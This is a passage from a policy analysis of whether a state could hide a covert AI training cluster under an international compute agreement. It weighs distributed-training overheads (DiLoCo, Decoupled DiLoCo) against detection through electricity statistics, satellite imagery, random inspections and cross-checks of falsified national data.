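The last column is the fairer measure of the efficiency lost by splitting. Even with one replica, DiLoCo does better than ordinary training because of its outer step, and a state with a single site could also use DiLoCo. The apparent gain from two replicas comes from the outer step, not from having two sites.

The conversion assumes that the developer closes the gap by increasing model size and data in the same proportion, and that the scaling law continues to hold. The second assumption is doubtful. The law predicts that ordinary training's loss should fall by 8.4% from 4 to 10 billion parameters, but it fell by only 6.0%. At that slower rate, eight replicas would need 37% more computing than ordinary training, rather than 25%, and 54% more than DiLoCo with one replica, rather than 36%. Epoch AI's *How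 far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) similarly estimates that going from one replica to eight is like losing a third of the computing, so a developer would need 1.5 times as much.

Charles and colleagues emphasize that the gap narrows as models grow. With eight replicas, it fell from 3.9% at 35 million parameters to 1.1% at 2.4 billion. If that trend continued, the gap would vanish at the model sizes an agreement would restrict.

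The larger runs leave it unclear whether DiLoCo catches up with ordinary training as models grow. With four replicas, the fitted laws predict that it should do so at around 4 billion parameters, but its loss was still 0.2% higher at that size and 0.3% higher at 10 billion. These runs used predicted settings instead of searching for the best ones, which may account for the difference. The researchers did not test eight replicas above 2.4 billion parameters.

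### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo method, every site has to wait for the others at the end of a round. Google's newer version, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, April 2026), removes the wait by adding a central program that combines whatever updates have arrived and leaves out late or broken sites. It also divides the model into 24 fragments and exchanges one per step while the chips keep working, so the traffic is steady instead of arriving in bursts.

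The new version also averages the length and direction of the sites' movements separately, which preserves the size of the update. Movements from different sites pointed in almost unrelated directions, so ordinary averaging cancels much of them. With eight sites, the ordinary average is only about 35% as long as a typical site's movement (1 ÷ √8).

Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, Google DeepMind's announcement, presents the main results side by side, but they come from different experiments.

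| Result | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed across four US regions | More than 10 times slower than in one place | About the same as in one place | Real run, 12 billion parameters |
| Bandwidth for eight data centers | 198 Gbps | 0.84 Gbps | Simulation, 5 billion parameters |
| Useful running time with frequent failures | 27%, or 58% if fault-tolerant | 88% | Simulation, 1.2 million chips |
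| Average benchmark score | 64.4% | 64.1% | Real training of Gemma 4 models |

The 12-billion-parameter run is the most direct evidence that distance need not slow training. It used eight groups of chips in four regions, connected by links of 2 to 5 Gbps, and exchanged data quickly enough for the chips to keep computing. The published results cover the run's speed but not the quality of the finished model. The ordinary training it was compared with was slow partly because it used the same narrow links, and Douillard and colleagues call the comparison "somewhat contrived" because a large project would arrange more bandwidth in advance.

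The 0.84 Gbps figure assumes that the sites compress their updates from 16 bits per value to 4. Without compression, they would need 3.3 Gbps. Both figures are for a small model with one-second steps, and larger models have larger updates to send. In a test on a model with 2 billion parameters, compressing to 4 bits raised the loss by only 0.09%, but compressing to 2 bits raised it by 32%.

*A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by simulating training over 1,000 km of fiber. The main task needed 5 bits per value and could tolerate sites missing about 2% of exchanges. The simulation used a network of only 22,000 parameters, so it is weak evidence about large models, but it suggests that a divided run would not need a nearly perfect connection.

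### How much do failures matter?

In the simulation, Decoupled DiLoCo does useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for fault-tolerant versions of ordinary training, which can continue with fewer chips when one fails. The 27% figure, which is less than a third of Decoupled DiLoCo's, is for ordinary training that has to stop whenever a chip fails.

For the running example, the advantage would be smaller still. At 1.6 kW each, 300 MW supports about 190,000 H100s, not 1.2 million.

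| Simulated chips | Ordinary training | Fault-tolerant ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 57% | 80% | 96% |
| 1,200,000 | 27% | 58% | 88% |

The simulation also assumes that each chip fails once a year on average, which Douillard and colleagues describe as aggressive. Meta's Llama 3 run had one interruption for every 5.8 years of chip time. At that rate, fault-tolerant training on 150,000 chips would probably do useful work about 97% of the time, leaving very little room for Decoupled DiLoCo to improve on it. A state that split its cluster would gain some protection from failures, but not enough to offset a large loss of efficiency from other causes.

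### Are the models equally good?

The benchmark scores of 64.1% and 64.4% are close enough that the difference could be chance. Splitting could still reduce training efficiency without changing the scores much, because benchmark scores rise slowly with extra computing. In another experiment by Douillard and colleagues, a 2-billion-parameter model trained in the ordinary way gained about 8 points when its data grew tenfold, from 26 to 260 billion tokens, and about 3 more when the data grew another fivefold. At those rates, gaining 0.3 points requires roughly 10 to 20% more training data.

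Other results suggest that the penalty shrinks with longer training. The same 2-billion-parameter model scored 0.7 points lower on text tasks under Decoupled DiLoCo than under ordinary training when trained on 26 billion tokens, but 0.4 points higher when trained on 1.3 trillion. A 25% overhead for eight sites may therefore be an overestimate for the newest methods, though nobody has published the loss comparison that would show this directly.

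### Larger runs and worse connections

A production system has also trained a larger model, with 100 billion parameters, across several sites. It used up to nine clusters with more than 10,000 processors, and its overhead was 6% compared with a single cluster.

Runs on volunteers' computers are at the other extreme. Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, over 40 days on 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips and internet connections. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster, so matching that cluster would take 59% more computing capacity. A state with its own data centers would have better chips, faster links and no volunteers leaving mid-run, so its overhead should be well below 59%.

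An earlier run, INTELLECT-1, trained a 10-billion-parameter model with DiLoCo. Its machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates, which added 18% to the training time. Epoch AI notes that newer methods could avoid much of this delay by exchanging data during computation.

No training run over the internet has come near the proposed caps. At the end of 2025, the largest had used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI, while the most permissive cap is 10^27. A state that relied on low-communication training to exceed that cap would have to scale the method up more than a thousandfold, and could run into problems that did not appear in smaller runs.

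### Work that divides more easily

Pretraining is the hardest part of training to divide among sites. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to favor the better attempts. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, which each site can do without exchanging gradients with the others.

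In reinforcement learning, a site that generates attempts needs only a copy of the model and a way to send back text. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up about 40 kilobytes, while a gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. If the training is asynchronous, the copy can be 2 to 5 updates old, so sites keep working while the next version arrives.

INTELLECT-2 used this method on a 32-billion-parameter model, with more than 800 machines. Producing attempts took four times as much computing as updating the model. At that ratio, if splitting increased the computing needed for updates by 25%, the total would rise by only 5%.

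Generating synthetic data, the text that one model writes to train another, is even easier to split between sites because they don't have to wait for each other. Epoch AI expects a real 10 GW cluster to spend much of its computing on synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and treats pure pretraining as the worst case. It is uncertain whether this mix of work will continue to favor divided clusters. Ege Erdil, an Epoch AI researcher, told Transformer in 2025 that reinforcement learning "is something we don't understand as well", and the developer of INTELLECT-2 trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

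### How much extra power would a divided cluster need?

The next table converts the overheads into the load that split sites would need to train as fast as a single 300 MW site, assuming that power rises in proportion to computing. That assumption slightly overstates the load where the overhead is time spent waiting, because waiting chips draw less power.

| Case | Overhead | Load needed |
|---|---|---|
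| Epoch AI's synchronous design | Up to 5% | Up to 315 MW |
| Nvidia, several data centers | 4% | 313 MW |
| Production run, up to nine clusters | 6% | 318 MW |
| DiLoCo, four replicas | 6–15% | 318–345 MW |
| DiLoCo, eight replicas | 25–54% | 375–462 MW |
| Pluralis-8B, volunteers' machines | 59% | 476 MW |

For a state that controls its own sites and the links between them, 5 to 25% is a reasonable range for the overhead in pretraining. Real runs on dedicated networks support the lower end. The upper end allows for lower-bandwidth links and for scaling to much larger models, which is unproven. An overhead of 50% is possible with eight or more sites and older methods, but a state that could obtain faster links would have little reason to accept it. For work that is mostly reinforcement learning or data generation, the overhead could be under 5%.

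Distributed training is therefore still less efficient, but the penalty is too small to deter a state that badly wants to avoid detection. Transformer infers a substantial penalty from the fact that AI companies keep building giant data centers. Epoch AI offers other explanations: a single campus needs permits from fewer authorities, is simpler to run, and can still be used if future training methods require more communication. These reasons would matter little to a government that issues its own permits and has a reason to spread out.

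The state could also keep the load at 300 MW and accept a longer run. With an overhead of 5 to 25%, reaching the most permissive cap would take 84 to 100 days instead of 80. Either choice uses more electricity in total, which slightly raises the chance that a national test detects the cluster.

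## What is the net effect once lost efficiency and extra sites are counted?

Splitting a cluster makes it harder to detect in electricity figures, but the lost training efficiency adds to its load. To compare the two effects, suppose a country has equal regions whose demand figures have independent errors of size σ, and a state divides a load L equally among k of them.

With one site, the ratio of load to noise is L/σ. With k sites, the combined noise of the affected regions is σ√k, so the ratio falls to L/(σ√k). If splitting adds an overhead c, the load grows to (1 + c)L and the ratio becomes

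(1 + c)L/(σ√k).

The overhead c cancels the gain from splitting across k sites only when 1 + c = √k, which requires an overhead of 41% for two sites, 183% for eight and 216% for ten. The highest overhead estimated in the previous section for eight DiLoCo replicas was 54%.

In the ten-region example, where national noise is 316 MW, realistic overheads make little difference.

| Overhead | Total load | Detection probability, evenly spread |
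|---|---|---|
| None | 300 MW | 24% |
| 5% | 315 MW | 26% |
| 25% | 375 MW | 32% |
| 54% | 462 MW | 43% |
| 216% (break-even) | 949 MW | 91% |

The break-even figure assumes that the inspector knows which regions to test. An inspector who doesn't know has a 66% chance of detecting 300 MW at a single site. The national test would have the same 66% chance of detecting an evenly spread load if that load reached about 650 MW, or 2.2 times the original. If regional errors had a correlation of 0.3, the load would have to reach about 1,250 MW, or 4.2 times the original.

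Once every region has a site, splitting the cluster further does not change the result of the electricity test. Thirty 10 MW sites, three in each region, add the same 30 MW per region as ten 30 MW sites, one in each.

### The risk that each site adds

Electricity figures are only one way to find a cluster. An analyst might notice cooling equipment in a satellite image, a technician might talk, or a customs officer might trace a shipment of chips. Let p be the probability that something of this kind exposes a particular site during the cluster's life. If the sites' risks are independent, the probability that at least one is exposed is

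1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each site has a 5% chance of being exposed, the chance that at least one is exposed is 40% for ten sites and 79% for thirty. Ten sites have a 76% chance of escaping the national electricity test and a 60% chance of escaping exposure. Multiplying these gives about a 45% chance of escaping both. The combined chance of detection is therefore about 55%, compared with 24% from the electricity test alone.

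A single site with the same 5% risk has a combined risk of 68%. Splitting into ten sites therefore still helps the state, but by much less than the drop from 66% to 24%. If p were above about 8.6% for every site, whatever its size, ten sites would be riskier than one.

Parshall uses a result from the theory of inspection games to relate such probabilities to a state's decision. A rational state cheats only if the probability of being caught is less than

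gain ÷ (gain + penalty).

With a 24% chance of detection, cheating is worthwhile if the gain is more than about a third of the penalty, but with a 55% chance the gain has to be at least 1.2 times the penalty.

The 55% figure, however, counts as success either an alarm from the electricity test, which may be false and only prompts a search, or the exposure of a site, which gives inspectors an address. If an alarm made inspectors search harder and raised p from 5% to 10%, the probability of finding a site would rise from 40% to 46%.

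Whether splitting the load helps hide it also depends on the country. In China, the national test detects 300 MW only 5.3% of the time, so splitting can barely lower that chance. At p = 5%, using ten sites would raise the combined probability of detection from about 10% to 43%. In France, spreading the load over twelve regions would lower the combined probability from about 82% to 54%. In Ireland, the national total reveals the load whether or not it is split.

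### How small a site can satellites find?

The 5% is an assumption, and the evidence suggests the true figure depends heavily on a site's size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how smaller data centers show fewer visible signs. They assume about 1 kW per H100-equivalent.

| Capacity | Load | Visible cooling | Where else it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
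| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small outdoor condensers | Packaged units of this kind are on 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10 MW data center fits in about 2,000 square meters. In the US, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones, so an array of towers beside a small building is unusual. A 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-meter shipping container.

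The number of places to check also grows. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These counts exclude the factories, hospitals and cold stores that can look similar.

The main test cited for the 10 MW limit is a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every sampled data center above 10 MW and missed all four below it, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. On that evidence, splitting 300 MW into thirty 10 MW sites would put each one at the edge of what the classifier can find, while ten 30 MW sites would all be well above that limit.

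Four misses are a very small sample. A classifier that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten note that their limit comes from a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. A high detection rate is also of limited use if the classifier flags many ordinary buildings. Scher and Thiergart expect satellites to have trouble telling data centers from other industrial buildings. Thermal images may help, because a working data center can stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

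The operators of the sampled data centers were also not trying to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten say that with active concealment, nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. At 1.6 kW per chip, that range is 16 to 160 MW, which includes the 30 MW sites in the example.

### What open searches have found

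Epoch AI's survey of AI data centers also indicates how well a search can work. In November 2025 it covered an estimated 15% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 the estimate was 44%, across 86 sites (Epoch AI's *AI data centers*), and on December 3 Epoch AI put it at 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30 to 79%.

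Coverage tripled in about a year, so the 15% largely reflected how far the search had progressed. The remaining 54% doesn't measure how often the search fails, because Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024.

The 46% figure is a poor estimate of p for a covert cluster. Epoch AI usually starts from a company announcement, a news story or an existing database, then uses images and permits to fill in the details. A covert site would offer few such leads. But an intelligence agency has informants and better satellites, so the survey doesn't set an upper limit on p.

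It also provides little information about small sites. Epoch AI gives a total capacity of 20.4 GW for 99 sites, an average of about 206 MW each. It warns that many data centers under 100 MW may be missing and could together hold a significant share of AI computing. Large sites can also be hard to identify, since a building of Amazon's standard design can house tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside.

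The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that ordinary satellite images work well for following construction but poorly for finding unknown data centers. It studies sites of at least 50 to 100 MW and notes that smaller ones may occupy existing buildings with no clear visual signature. In one of its cases, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, a specially commissioned flight photographed 35 gas turbines, though the company had sought permits for only 15. The violation was much easier to find because residents already knew where the site was.

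### Does the risk per site fall fast enough?

If halving the size of each site also halved p, doubling the number of sites would leave the total risk almost unchanged. Using more sites lowers the state's risk only if p falls faster than site size, and raises it if p falls more slowly. The table applies three assumptions about how p changes with size to a 300 MW cluster in the ten-region example. It assumes the inspector uses whichever electricity test works better, and it excludes the training overhead.

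| Sites | Size of each | p is 5% at any size | p is proportional to size (5% at 30 MW) | p is 50% from 10 MW up, 0.1% below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 MW | 68% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 100 MW | 35% | 56% | 91% |
| 10 | 30 MW | 55% | 55% | Over 99% |
| 30 | 10 MW | 84% | 54% | Over 99% |
| 100 | 3 MW | Over 99% | 54% | 32% |

With a constant p, a cluster split across a few sites is the hardest for the inspector to detect, because the first split removes most of the regional signal and each later one only adds to the risk of detection. With a proportional p, the number of sites hardly matters after the first split. In the last column, which is closest to the classifier's results, splitting makes detection more likely until the sites fall below 10 MW, and then makes it much less likely. The 50% and 0.1% are illustrative guesses, and concealment could bring the first far below 50%.

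The inspector could use visits to make up for satellites' weakness at detecting small sites. Parshall estimates how many random inspections would be needed to find at least one site of a covert training run in the United States. Parshall assumes each site is hidden behind the electricity meter of a business that uses at least five times as much power as the site, since grid monitoring should expose a site that is larger relative to its host.

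If inspectors visit a share f of the possible hosts, and a visit to a host with a hidden site finds it with probability d, the run escapes detection with probability (1 − df)^k, which is the earlier formula with p = df. Parshall takes the number of sites from a modified version of the simulator in Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The next table assumes that the run uses 10^27 FLOP, that inspectors make a fixed total of 154 visits over two years, and that every visit to a host with a hidden site finds it.

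| H100s per site | Sites needed | Possible hosts | p for each site | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 12 | About 690 | 22% | 95% |
| 128 | 174 | About 21,000 | 0.7% | 72% |
| 16 | 1,313 | About 235,000 | 0.07% | 58% |

From the largest sites to the smallest, the number of sites grows about 110-fold, but the number of possible hosts grows about 340-fold. Here p falls faster than the number of sites rises, so small sites are safer for the evader. The difference is modest, though, because increasing visits from 77 to 267 a year would restore the 95% even for 16-chip sites. By comparison, US workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

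The same method suggests that 3 MW sites are much less safe from detection than the 32% in the earlier table implies. A 300 MW cluster would need about a hundred of them, and if these were hidden among the roughly 690 possible hosts, about 20 random visits would find one with 95% probability. Larger covert sites have fewer possible hosts. Parshall counts only about fifty US industrial sites that use enough power to mask a load of around 30 MW, all in heavily documented industries such as oil refining and steelmaking. If ten covert sites were hidden among them, a dozen random visits would find one with the same probability.

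These counts are optimistic in several ways. If a visit to the right host finds the site only half the time, the inspector needs twice as many visits. Parshall also tested a simple screen that flags a lasting 20% rise in a meter's monthly energy, and it missed 17 to 26% of the sites it should have caught. Adding the missed sites' hosts back to the pool roughly doubles the visits again. Above all, Parshall considers a private group hiding from its own government, which can enter the buildings and trust the meters, while a foreign inspector can do neither unless the agreement provides for visits.

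### Sites that share staff, suppliers and fiber

The formula for k sites assumes that each site's risk of exposure is independent, but one state builds and runs them all. Suppose its method of disguise is equally likely to work everywhere or fail everywhere, and p is 0.5% if it works and 9.5% if it fails. The average is still 5%, but the chance of exposing at least one site falls from 40% to 34% for ten sites and from 79% to 54% for thirty. Parshall raises a similar problem with repeat visits. A site that one inspection misses is likely to escape the next one too, and no number of visits will find a site with a perfect disguise.

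The risk that someone reveals the project depends more on the size of the workforce than on the number of sites. Parshall estimates that every 16 chips need about one hands-on repair a year. At that rate, a 300 MW cluster of H100s would need about 11,700 repairs a year, or 32 a day, whether or not it was split up. Splitting it would add guards, managers and electricians. If each of 500 people had an independent 0.1% chance of revealing the project, the chance that at least one would do so would be 39%. With 700 people, it would be 50%.

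When sites share features, finding one can also help inspectors find the others. Epoch AI confirmed an Amazon data center in Mississippi by comparing its buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana, and it came across Amazon and Microsoft sites in Ohio while looking for one of Meta's. If a state repeated one design, inspectors could compare suspected sites with the first one they found. Purchase records from a common supplier could list several sites' addresses.

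The fiber between sites adds a risk that a single site doesn't have. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the most distinctive traffic of a training run normally stays on the data center's internal network, where outsiders can't see it. When a state divides the run, the sites have to exchange gradients or parameters regularly over external links. Low-communication training reduces this traffic and encryption can hide its content, but each link still leads to another site.

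## What if the suspected state controls the figures?

A government that can hide a cluster can probably also edit its own electricity statistics. The detection probabilities so far come from comparing a hidden load with honest errors, and they mean little if an official subtracts the load before publication. Removing the running example's 2.63 TWh would lower China's 2025 total by only 0.025%, usually too little to change the published growth rate.

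Nuclear accounting has the same weakness, because the theorem that favors the national total assumes honest data. Inspectors therefore remeasure a random sample of items, calculate the average difference from the operator's declared values and adjust the whole balance for it. An outsider with only the published electricity figures can't remeasure anything, but can check whether the figures agree with one another.

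### The books have to balance

In the earlier example, a country generates 100 TWh, exports 5 TWh, loses 6 TWh in its wires and leaves 89 TWh for customers. Suppose a 300 MW cluster uses 2.63 TWh of that 89. If officials delete the cluster from consumption alone, losses seem to rise from 6.0% to 8.6% of generation. If they also delete it from generation, the totals balance again, but power plants seem to burn 2.7% more fuel for each unit of electricity. In a country that runs on coal, fuel use would seem to rise from about 300 to 308 grams per kWh, when a national average normally changes by a gram or two a year. To hide that rise, officials would also have to remove roughly a million tonnes of coal from the fuel accounts, and then from the figures for mining, imports or stocks.

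A state that edits only the supply figures or only the consumption figures can make itself easier to catch, because the edit changes the gap between them. Demand depends on the weather and the economy, but losses depend mostly on the network, which changes slowly. The table assumes that the gap normally varies by 0.3% of demand from year to year, and uses the same 5% false-alarm probability as before.

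| Country | Chance of detecting 300 MW in honest demand figures | Chance of detecting its removal from consumption alone |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5% | 6% |
| France | 14% | 62% |
| Kazakhstan | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| Ireland | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

The 0.3% figure is optimistic for some countries. In the United States, growth in generation and sales differed by 0.4 percentage points in 2024. If the gap in France varied by 1% of demand, the edit would be no easier to find than the load itself.

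A careful state would edit every data series to match, and then only records outside its control could expose the change. Records of fuel imports are the most useful, because the exporting country measures them too. A gas plant supplying 300 MW all year burns about half a billion cubic meters of gas. Ireland uses only about 5 billion a year and gets most of it through pipelines from Britain, so Irish officials could not leave a tenth of the country's gas out of their figures without contradicting British records. Electricity flows across a border can be checked in a similar way, since both countries meter them.

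These checks are weaker for a country that produces its own fuel. They hardly work for hydroelectric, wind and solar power, which leave no fuel record. An inspector would have to compare the reported output with rainfall, wind or sunshine, and those comparisons have errors of several percent.

### How large an edit could pass in China?

China's full count of generation exceeded its consumption figure by 207 TWh in 2025. The official growth rates imply a gap of 207 to 226 TWh in 2024, so the gap either stayed about the same or shrank by up to 19 TWh. Deleting 2.63 TWh from consumption would widen the gap by far less than this 19 TWh uncertainty, while deleting 17.5 TWh, the annual use of a 2,000 MW cluster, would widen it by only slightly less than the uncertainty.

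Fuel data don't reduce this uncertainty much. A million tonnes of coal is about 0.02% of what China burns, and China mines roughly nine-tenths of its own coal, so foreign records cover little of the total. If officials removed the cluster's electricity from the accounts but left its coal in, the average fuel use of thermal plants would rise by about a tenth of a gram per kWh.

Official Chinese figures can also disagree for reasons that the government has not explained. Agora Energy China's *China’s energy transition and climate status report 2026* (2026) gives three values for the fall in carbon emissions per unit of GDP during the last five-year plan. The planning agency reported a cumulative fall of 17.7%, but the official annual rates add up to only 12.4%, and Agora's own estimate is 14.3%. The government changed the definition in 2024 and has not published a detailed reconciliation of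 the old and new methods. An inspector would have great trouble detecting a deliberate edit to the figures if it was made at the same time as such a change.

In China, then, the state could almost certainly falsify the figures by 300 MW without being detected, but it would gain little, because a load that size would not show in unaltered national totals anyway. In Ireland, the same change would be detected. Falsification matters most in electricity systems between these two in size, and in the small provinces of large countries, where a load too small to notice in national figures would stand out in unaltered local ones.

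### What economists found when they checked

Economists have often checked China's GDP figures against its electricity figures, which they expected officials to have less reason to falsify. In 2007 Li Keqiang, who later became premier, told the US ambassador that GDP figures were "man-made" and that he judged the economy of Liaoning province by its electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

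Wallace (2014), in *Juking the Stats?*, tested this idea by subtracting electricity growth from GDP growth in 30 provinces over ten years. He compared ordinary years with those in which a province's party secretary or governor changed. The difference was 1.02 percentage points larger in years with a change of leadership, even after he allowed for industrial growth. This fits his theory that officials exaggerate GDP when promotions are at stake, but the evidence is fairly weak because the estimate has a standard error of 0.52 points.

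The test is also much too coarse to find a cluster. One percentage point of an average Chinese province's electricity use is now about 380 MW, and Wallace needed 299 annual observations to find an effect of that size. A gap between the two growth rates doesn't prove falsification either, because a country that moves from steel toward services needs less electricity for each unit of GDP. EIA's *Making Sense of Chinese Energy Statistics* relates shifts in China's power data to the changing structure of its economy.

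Wallace's reasoning is more worrying for an inspector than his numbers are. He trusts electricity data because few people pay attention to them, and he expects politically sensitive figures to be manipulated. An AI agreement that relied on electricity data would make them politically sensitive, so their past reliability would be a poor guide to their reliability under the agreement.

He also mentions a case closer to a covert cluster than inflated GDP is. Around 2000, the government was closing small coal mines on safety grounds, which gave people a reason to leave real activity out of the energy accounts. Official statistics understated coal use until a later adjustment.

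Chinese officials may have falsified electricity figures in 2012, when the economy was slowing. Taipei Times (2012) reported that local and provincial officials had forced power plant managers to hide the full extent of the slowdown from Beijing. An executive with access to grid data said that consumption in Shandong and Jiangsu had fallen more than 10% in May from a year earlier, while cities and provinces nationwide were reporting flat or slightly rising use. The two provinces used roughly 840 TWh that year. If they reported no change for May, they overstated that month's average load by more than 9,000 MW, or 30 times the load in the running example.

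Coal stocks at the port of Qinhuangdao supported the executive's account. They had reached a record 9.5 million tonnes because power plants were burning less than expected. But the sources were mostly anonymous, and the statistics bureau denied that anyone had overstated economic data. Powering a 300 MW cluster for a year would take only about a tenth of that coal, so stockpiles could confirm a fraud on the scale alleged in 2012 but not one that hid a single cluster.

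In *On the Reliability of Chinese Output Figures* (2013), Fernald, Malkin and Spiegel of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco tested the wider suspicion that China's official figures are unreliable. They used trade records from the United States, the European Union, Japan and other partners, which Chinese officials could not alter. They measured how closely China's GDP had followed this trade from 2000 to 2009, then used trade to predict GDP through 2012. The official slowdown roughly matched the prediction, and they found no sign that the true slowdown was worse.

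This doesn't show that the electricity figures are free of manipulation, because they did not test those figures separately. They included electricity production in another index as one of the data series less open to manipulation. They also note that their method would miss a bias that was present throughout. Similarly, a demand baseline includes the electricity use of any cluster that was running from the start.

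The bank's later work is more reassuring, and suggests that electricity figures follow real activity when nobody has a strong reason to change them. *Is China Fudging its Figures?* (2015) tested several sets of indicators against other countries' exports to China, and the set that fit best combined electricity with rail freight, raw materials and retail sales. *Is China Fudging Its GDP Figures?* (2019) used eight indicators and found that Chinese statistics had generally become more reliable. However, neither paper's method could detect a change of 0.025%.

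Reforms that stop local officials from falsifying data don't stop the national government from doing so. *China Data Fraud Spreads* (Lelyveld, 2012) reports that China made 700,000 companies send their data directly to the statistics bureau. This bypasses provincial officials who might inflate the figures, but a national government would also need to involve fewer people to hide a load.

Some local officials in China now have an incentive to understate coal use and emissions. According to Agora Energy China, provinces face annual assessments from 2026 on coal consumption, carbon emissions and other measures, and the results affect officials' careers. An inspector who found coal missing from a province's accounts would have to consider that its leaders might have left it out to meet a climate target.

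### What better access would reveal

More detailed data make a load easier to detect and a false figure harder to maintain. The table assumes a country the size of France, with twelve equal regions and local substations that carry an average of 50 MW each.

| Data | Average load | 10 MW as a share | 300 MW as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| National total | 50,900 MW | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Regional load | 4,200 MW | 0.2% | 7% |
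| Local substation | 50 MW | 20% | Too large for it |
| Customer's meter | The customer's own use | 100% | 100% |

Hourly regional data show when demand is low and a cluster's share of it is largest. A cluster that runs around the clock draws as much power at 4 a.m. as at 6 p.m., so if regional demand falls to 3,000 MW at night, a 300 MW cluster makes up a tenth of it. But a constant load is also the simplest for the state to subtract from the figures, because taking 300 MW off every hour leaves the daily pattern and the response to temperature unchanged. To detect the subtraction, the inspector would have to compare the reported demand with hourly output from power plants and flows to neighboring regions.

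Inspectors can check substation readings as nuclear inspectors check material, by remeasuring a sample. If the country has 1,000 substations and inspectors put their own meters on 50 chosen at random, the sample has a 5% chance of including any one substation whose reading the state has falsified. If the state has ten sites on ten substations and falsifies all ten readings, the chance that the sample includes at least one rises to 40%. The state can't avoid this by falsifying readings at other substations instead, because the true reading at the cluster's own substation would show the load.

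Sampling works only if the state can't predict where the meters will be and the list of substations is complete. Satellite images could help check the list by showing power lines that lead to a substation missing from it, much as Reeves traced lines across the Urals for the CIA.

Inspectors could also measure supply by metering every large power plant and cross-border power line. This would give them an independent national total, and in a small country it might take only a few dozen meters. They would need to measure each plant's gross output as well as what it sends to the grid, because electricity used inside the plant never reaches the grid's meters.

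### Telling a cluster from a smelter

A large customer's daily load pattern is only a partial clue to what the customer does. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a computing site's load as typically high and continuous, with little difference between day and night. Telephone exchanges, refrigerated warehouses and many factories have the same pattern. Looking only at larger loads doesn't solve the problem in a country with many cryptocurrency mines, because mines can be large too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an EIA count of 137 mines in the United States, which total 10,275 MW of capacity and average 75 MW each, with some as large as 500 MW.

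Readings taken every second may distinguish an AI cluster from a cold store better than hourly ones. ARI's *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure* notes that data center workloads can rise or fall within seconds. In synchronous training, thousands of chips pause together to exchange data, and Meta's engineers described power swings of tens of megawatts in large runs. A cold store's demand doesn't swing this way. But operators install equipment to smooth these swings and protect the grid, so a steady reading would not rule out training.

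A customer's shipments may reveal more than its electricity load. At 14 MWh per tonne, a smelter drawing 300 MW makes about 188,000 tonnes of aluminum a year, all of which has to leave by truck, train or ship. An inspector who saw the electricity use but no metal or ore would know that the site was not a smelter. This check doesn't work for a supposed cryptocurrency mine or ordinary data center, because neither ships a physical product. ARI adds that a utility sees only a site's total load, without the split between computing and cooling. Someone therefore has to look inside to tell either one from an AI cluster.

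### What could a treaty ask for?

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which five include power monitoring, six include inspection on request, and four include both. They do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the difficulty here. The costs below are rough estimates for a country the size of France.

| Option | Cost | Likely objection |
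|---|---|---|
| Register of large connections | About $1,000 per site each year | Lists military and industrial sites |
| Raw hourly data | Very low, since operators already collect them | Shows industrial activity and weak points in the grid |
| Inspectors' own meters | $5 million for 50 substations, $100 million for 1,000 | Foreign devices on critical infrastructure |
| Inspection on request | Tens of thousands of dollars per visit | Access to secret sites |

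The meter costs are based on $100,000 per installation. Even metering every substation would cost about 2% as much as the 190,000 H100s that 300 MW can support, at roughly $30,000 per chip.

A register of large loads would build on rules that already exist or are under discussion. The US register starts at 50 MW, and 商傳媒 reports that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation has proposed reliability standards for computing loads of that size on lines above 100 kilovolts. A 50 MW threshold would cover a 300 MW cluster at one site but miss it if it were split across ten 30 MW sites. EIA's proposed survey would start at 1 MW and also cover campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. Voltgrid News estimates that respondents would spend a total of 12,200 hours, or $1.16 million, a year on the survey, about $830 per site.

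Germany's requirements for data centers go further than the European Union's, according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*. The US Energy Department has asked for continuous tracking of whether large projects in PJM's territory start up or are delayed, cut back or canceled (Howland 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). The department wants this information to assign costs, but an inspector could also use it to remove declared loads from the baseline.

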